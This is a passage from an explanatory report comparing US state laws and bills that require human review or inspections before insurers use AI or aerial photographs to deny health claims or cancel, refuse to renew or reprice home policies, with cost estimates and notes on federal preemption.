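The laws differ in how much they require of the reviewer. Patients allege that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files. That practice would clearly break Washington's rule, because the doctor would not have reviewed any of the three things on the list, and it would be hard to call it independent judgement in Utah. In Georgia, the dispute would be over whether signing counts as taking part in a review. An insurer in Iowa would have to show that something besides the software's output supported the refusal.

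A doctor might open each file, glance at the patient's history and agree with the software after 72 seconds. Washington's rule is the easiest to check, because an examiner can see from the computer's records whether the doctor opened the right documents, though not whether the doctor thought about them. Utah's wording comes closer to what patients need, but it is harder to enforce, because a doctor who agrees with the software may have reached the same view independently.

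The four laws, as National Law Review describes them, don't require insurers to test whether reviewers judge cases independently, for example by hiding the recommendation at first or planting test cases.

Under Iowa's law, AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. Covering delays and downgrades matters because an insurer can save money without refusing a request. If a doctor asks for 20 days in a nursing home and the insurer approves 14, the patient has an approval but still has to leave six days early. A rule that covered only outright refusals would give insurers a reason to use software for partial ones.

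Patients also need a way to find out who refused them. In Washington, the insurer must tell the patient and the provider the credentials and specialties of the professional who oversaw the denial. In Iowa, insurers must vouch for the reviewer's qualifications only to the provider, though they must also give written reasons for a refusal and explain how to appeal.

Washington's insurers must also report each year what percentage of their refusals involved AI. That figure will show how common the software is, but not how well the reviewers are doing. A Hawaii Senate bill, *Relating to Insurance* (2026), as introduced in January, would have health insurers track more useful numbers: how often clinicians override the software, how often patients appeal, how often those appeals succeed, and the error rates found in audits. A regulator could use the audits and override rates together to start telling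 good review from automatic agreement.

State laws leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Federal rules also govern Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the lawsuits over nH Predict.

### Claims on homes, cars and flood policies

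A New Jersey bill, A5494, would extend the human-only denial rule beyond health insurance. It would stop insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a homeowner, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*).

The penalty is large compared with the cost of a reviewer. At $60 an hour, a half-hour review of a claim costs $30, so one maximum penalty would pay for about 166 such reviews. But a 72-second review costs only $1.20, so an insurer that wanted to avoid the penalty as cheaply as possible would choose the shorter review unless the state also checked what the reviewer did.

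The bill applies to claims, so it would help Dahl if software denied his claim for storm damage. It would not stop software from declining to renew his policy before the storm, which would leave him with no cover for the damage.

### What insurance commissioners expect

For underwriting and cancellation, state regulators have mostly issued guidance. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had adopted it by the end of 2025. The bulletin restates that existing laws against unfair practices apply to decisions made with AI. It also calls for each insurer to have a written programme for managing its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors, and to be able to show its records to a regulator.

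The bulletin doesn't require a person to approve anything. It treats the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one of several factors in an insurer's assessment of a system's risk. An insurer could therefore change prices automatically with only light checks and still meet the bulletin's expectations, as long as it could justify that approach. It would need stronger controls for software that ends policies by itself.

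Colorado has gone further in regulating the models, with a 2021 law that requires insurers to check whether their algorithms and outside consumer data discriminate unfairly, for example by race. The state applied it first to life insurance and later to car and health insurance. Such testing can find patterns across thousands of customers that a person reading one file would miss, but it won't catch an error in a single file, such as the photograph of the wrong house in Dahl's.

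Some states have written guidance specifically about aerial photographs, and the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 1559 (Calderon)* (2026) quotes two examples. In March 2024, Connecticut's insurance department asked insurers to confirm damage with a physical inspection, or accept a report from a licensed contractor, unless the photograph shows unequivocal material damage. New Hampshire's commissioner issued stricter guidance in February 2025, after complaints about roofs that insurers had misjudged from the air. Insurers there should follow up suspected problems with an inspection. If the owner disputes the finding, they should inspect the property even when they think the photograph is compelling.

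An inspection requirement has an advantage over a second signature because an inspector who visits the house gets new information. An inspector would also have caught the error in Dahl's case without his help. The post office returned the letter sent to him, so a rule that depended on his reply would not have protected him.

### Bills on aerial photographs

Legislators in California, New York and Hawaii have introduced bills with similar protections. California's AB 1559 passed two Assembly committees by votes of 17–0 and 15–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1559 (Calderon)* (2026), and would start on July 1, 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1559* (2026) records that a Senate committee passed it 6–0 on June 10, 2026 and sent it to another committee. New York's bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the insurance law* (2026), went to the Assembly's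 insurance committee in April. The table compares the three bills, using the April 13 version of California's and the versions introduced in New York and Hawaii.

| | California | Hawaii | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | The insurer cancels, declines to renew or reduces cover because of an image | An image is the sole basis for the action | An image is at least part of the basis for ending or reducing cover, or raising the premium by more than 10% |
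| Oldest image allowed | 180 days, unless an inspection confirms the problem | 12 months, with exceptions | 180 days |
| What the owner can do | See the image, dispute it and request an inspection | Send evidence or certify a repair within at least 60 days | Appeal, request an inspection, and have at least 60 days to make repairs |

Under Hawaii's "sole basis" test, an insurer could add a second reason, such as the age of the house, and argue that the photograph was no longer the sole basis. New York's wording, "in whole or in part", rules out that argument. However, New York defines an aerial image as one taken from an aircraft, drone or other airborne device. A satellite is arguably not airborne, so insurers might claim that the law does not cover satellite pictures. California and Hawaii mention satellites explicitly.

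The New York bill would also apply to the 15% increase in Pruitt's home insurance premium if a photograph contributed to her house's score. An insurer could avoid the bill's requirements by raising her premium 10% two years in a row, for a total increase of 21%.

Limits on the age of photographs wouldn't have saved Dahl's policy, because his was 62 days old when the insurer posted the notice, well within every limit in the table. Seeing the image would have helped him if the letter had arrived.

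New York's bill offers the strongest protection to an owner who appeals, because the insurer's decision can't take effect until the appeal is over. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Residential property insurance images* (2025), gave owners a chance to dispute an image before their policy ended, but it didn't require the policy to continue if the insurer was slow to answer.

Of these bills, only Hawaii's would require an insurer to get the owner's written consent before sharing an image, or a rating derived from it, with another insurer in a form that identifies the owner or the house. Such a rule might have helped the Pennsylvania homeowner who found himself "red-flagged" when he looked for another policy.

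California passed a more general law in September 2026. SB 1301 requires insurers to give homeowners clear reasons for not renewing a policy and a chance to fix any problems (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs fire insurance reforms but vetoes two bills*, 2026). It also generally requires 90 days' notice, up from 75. None of these measures requires a person to review the decision, but they all give the owner more time and information to find a mistake.

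### The dispute over cost and delay

Insurers argue that aerial pictures are safer than sending someone up a ladder and less intrusive than an inspection inside the home, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1559 (Calderon)* (2026). If a law makes them inspect every suspicious roof in person, they lose much of the saving from using pictures.

In the earlier example of 6,700 flagged homes, inspecting them all at $685 each would cost about $4.6 million. Having a reviewer check the files at $100 each came to $6.85 million, including the cost of the reviewer's mistakes in a fifth of cases. Inspection would therefore be cheaper, even counting only the insurer's own losses, if inspectors were wrong less than about 7% of the time. All the figures except the inspector's fee are invented, and an insurer whose model raised fewer false alarms would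 gain less from inspections.

Delay is a weaker objection for non-renewals, because a 60-day repair period fits inside a 90-day notice and doesn't extend the insurer's coverage. For a cancellation during the term, 60 extra days would cost about $400 per flagged home in the same example. That would be worth it if owners used the time to prevent at least 18% of wrongful cancellations.

California's first attempt at an aerial-image law, AB 75, shows that insurers may accept such rules. The Assembly's insurance committee says insurers' trade groups dropped their opposition after negotiations because they thought the market could absorb the effects. Verisk, which sells aerial images and builds risk models, continued to object. It argued that the 180-day limit on the age of images would in effect ban the wildfire and catastrophe models that California had recently allowed insurers to use. The state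 takes at least 150 days to review a catastrophe model, so the images used to build one would be too old by the time an insurer could use it.

The committee thought this unlikely because the bill regulated insurers' decisions, not model builders. AB 75 still stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2025. Its successor, AB 1559, makes an exception for old pictures used only to develop certain state-reviewed models. For example, an insurer could train a wildfire model on photographs from 2019, but it would still need a recent picture or an inspection before using the model to drop Dahl.

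Consumer groups want more than a person's signature on a decision. United Policyholders (2026) strongly supported AB 1559, which would give owners the picture and the right to an inspection. Complaints after the Los Angeles fires show why it matters whether a reviewer has seen the home. Victims said that an adjuster visited their damaged home and estimated the loss, and then other adjusters who had never been there reduced the estimate. A ban on automated denials would not have prevented these reductions, because people made them.

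A bill requiring insurers to hand over the original estimate and every revision passed the legislature without industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a related bill, saying they would unnecessarily put parts of existing regulations into law. Consumer Watchdog, which co-sponsored the bills, replied that nothing in the state's insurance code requires companies to share revised estimates.

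### Could federal law override the states?

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to replace many of them. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress, not the order itself, could stop a state from enforcing its law.

Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law generally doesn't override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. A national AI law that didn't mention insurance might therefore leave Washington State's rule on medical denials in place but override a general state AI law that also covered insurers. Congress could override both by naming insurance in the new law.

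### What enforcement has shown so far

Most of the laws written for AI are too new to have produced results. Washington's and Iowa's rules on medical denials took effect this summer, Georgia's and Utah's start in January, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are a year away. The evidence comes from older laws that happen to cover automated decisions.

Some of the law concerns explaining automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit record and a high income. When the customer asked, the bank gave only general information about its scoring. The authority did not fine the bank for automating the refusal. Pennsylvania's agreement with GEICO likewise didn't require anyone to approve the company's cancellations.

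Medicare Advantage has the longest record with a rule that only a person may deny a request. Federal regulations already require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a request before the plan refuses it as medically unnecessary. That rule was in force in June 2019, when 13% of the refused requests in the inspector general's sample met Medicare's coverage rules. Some of those requests were refused over missing documents, and the rate might have been higher without the reviewers. The inspector general found the mistakes by sampling refusals afterwards, but none of the four new state laws, as National Law Review describes them, requires insurers to pay for such a sample.
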